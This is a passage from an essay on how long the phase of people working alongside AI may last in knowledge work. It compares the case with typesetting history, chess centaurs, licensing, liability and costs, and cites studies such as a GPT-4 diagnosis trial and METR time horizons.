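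Professionals may need experience with the tool as well as in their profession. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The trial used only a few cases, and somebody had already examined the patients and written up the findings.

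The losses in the meta-analysis came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or a picture, teams tended to do better than either member alone, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could be due to chance. Much knowledge work involves creating something, so the average loss across all experiments probably makes knowledge workers' prospects look worse than they are.

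### What could shorten the phase

AI can improve without its users replacing equipment. In typesetting, each major step required a new kind of machine, and the later steps came about a decade apart. A company using AI can switch to a better model within days and keep the same staff and procedures.

Chess programs also ran on ordinary computers, cost little and got better every year, yet their centaur era still lasted about two decades. Regular improvement shortens a phase only if it is fast relative to how much improvement is still needed. METR's time horizons for AI now double every few months, which would be an extraordinary pace in any of the older trades. AI also speeds up the development of its own successors, at least at the companies that build it, whereas the Linotype did not speed up the invention of the phototypesetter.

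Software also spreads without new industrial equipment. AT&T took decades to convert its telephone exchanges, but desktop publishing was shrinking typesetting shops within a few years because customers needed only a personal computer and a printer. AI needs even less new equipment, since most users already own a suitable computer or phone.

Of the arguments for a shorter phase, this one has the most support from the past cases. But it applies only to the time between having a tool that works and using it widely, not to how long the tool takes to become good enough to work alone.

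AI may take over the checking as well. In Edwards's winning game, a person had the idea and a computer confirmed it. In translation and programming, AI now mostly produces the draft and a person checks it. If AI could also check reliably, the person would have little left to do.

AI can't yet do this reliably. The AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index passed far too much bad work, and Marmorstein wrote in May 2026 that a coding agent and an AI reviewer would soon break a company's product if left alone with the plans for it. At the rate METR reports, time horizons have more than tripled since then, so that observation may already be out of date.

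Finally, AI affects many occupations at once. In the 1890s hand compositors could learn the Linotype, and a century later some typesetters became designers. Today AI can do part of many of the jobs that a designer or translator might turn to instead. That makes losing a job more serious for the worker, but it is less clear whether it makes the phase shorter or longer.

A broad tool makes it easier for one trade to absorb the work of others. PageMaker let designers do the typesetter's work, but AI may let them also do the work of illustrators, animators and copywriters. On the other hand, people who can't find other work may accept lower pay, which gives employers less reason to replace them quickly. Some displaced compositors tried this in the 1890s by working for less than the union rate. This can delay replacement only while workers can live on less than the AI costs, and the price of a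 given amount of AI work keeps falling.

### What could lengthen the phase

Marmorstein argues that software jobs will disappear only when people have nothing left to contribute, and that AI writing better code than people is not enough for that to happen. A good software engineer is valuable because an employer can leave the engineer alone for months and find the product improved. Even if AI learned to do that, Marmorstein says, people would keep a place in the industry as long as teams of people and AI agents did better than agents alone.

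One gap in this argument is that a task may still need a person but no longer need a specialist, as happened to desktop publishers. The programmer's remaining work could likewise pass to the accountant or shop owner who knows what the software should do.

A person's contribution must also be worth more than it costs. Suppose an AI charges $20 for a report worth $500 to a client, and an expert who charges $80 could raise its value to $550. The client would come out $480 ahead with the AI alone but only $450 ahead with the expert's help, so they have no reason to hire the expert. Jobs can also last longer than Marmorstein's rule would allow, as they did for the New York printers who reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print.

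Companies often take years to reorganise around a new tool, as the New York Times did even after its printers had agreed to the change. An office that adopts AI has to decide who gives it instructions, what information it may see and who approves the result. The Times example suggests this delays the change by several years rather than decades. A new company can avoid most of that delay by organising its work around AI from the start, and a client who hires freelancers has very little to reorganise.

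Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Supervised driving is the best current example, because a car that drives well nearly all the time still needs a driver if its rare mistakes can kill someone. Renderers whose pictures may mislead a planning board and translators of medicine instructions are still needed for the same reason.

Responsibility can move from the specialist to someone else, though. When newspapers installed terminals, writers became responsible for their own spelling. A company can also accept responsibility for its machine, as the operator of a driverless taxi does, once mistakes are rare enough that it can afford to pay for them. This argument is therefore strongest where a mistake is expensive, cannot be undone and may go unnoticed for a long time, and it is weak for work such as writing product descriptions.

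Laws and contracts have lengthened semi-automated phases before, but by less than people often suppose. The phase lasted 82 years in New York typesetting, and union contracts account for at most 15 of them. Few of the designers, writers and programmers who now compete with AI have contracts that could stop an employer from using it.

Doctors and lawyers have stronger protection because the law reserves some of their work for people with a licence. Unlike the New York printers' job guarantees, licensing keeps a profession open to newcomers, and it could lengthen the phase for as long as legislators keep the licensing rules. But it protects only the reserved tasks. A patient can ask a chatbot about a rash without breaking any law, just as a traveller could book a flight without a travel agent.

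Growing demand can add jobs during a phase, but it is a poor reason to expect the phase to last longer. It may even shorten the phase, because automating the last step saves money on more units. Software could follow this pattern if cheap programs lead companies to order many more of them.

### Chess as a guide to paid work

The centaur phase could be shorter in other work than chess suggests. A chess player wants to win, and even a tiny improvement may justify days of effort. Nobody pays the player by the hour or asks whether the improvement is worth the cost. In 2014, the centaurs' advantage was about one extra point in every 18 games. Most customers would not pay a specialist for such a small gain, and many would have switched to the program years earlier, when it became good enough.

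Chess programs also improved with far less funding than AI has now. Hobbyists and small companies wrote many of the best ones, and Stockfish is free. If the length of the era depended on how much work went into the programs, two decades is too long an estimate for software or translation, where some of the world's richest companies are competing.

But chess could also make the phase look shorter than it will be. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. AlphaZero learned this way, and by the end of 2017 it could beat the strongest conventional program. Nobody can score an architect's design or a company's strategy so quickly, and experts may disagree about which of two versions is better. A chess program also receives the whole position as input, while an AI agent at work may lack information that a colleague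 mentioned in a meeting.

Near-perfect play limits what a person can add in chess, because the best possible result against a perfect opponent is probably a draw. Most knowledge work has no such limit. A client who gets a flawless program can ask for a bigger one, and people may still contribute to that after they have stopped improving the small one. Architectural rendering lasted through several generations of software in much this way, as clients came to expect better pictures.

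Chess also had no employers to reorganise and no regulators to satisfy, so a player could stop helping the program from one game to the next. The end of this phase in chess is therefore a better guide to when AI could do the work without people than to when companies will stop using people for it.

Professional chess players still had work after the centaur era ended, because spectators and sponsors pay to see people compete. Some artists and performers may benefit from a similar preference for human work, but few customers care whether a person laid out their brochure.
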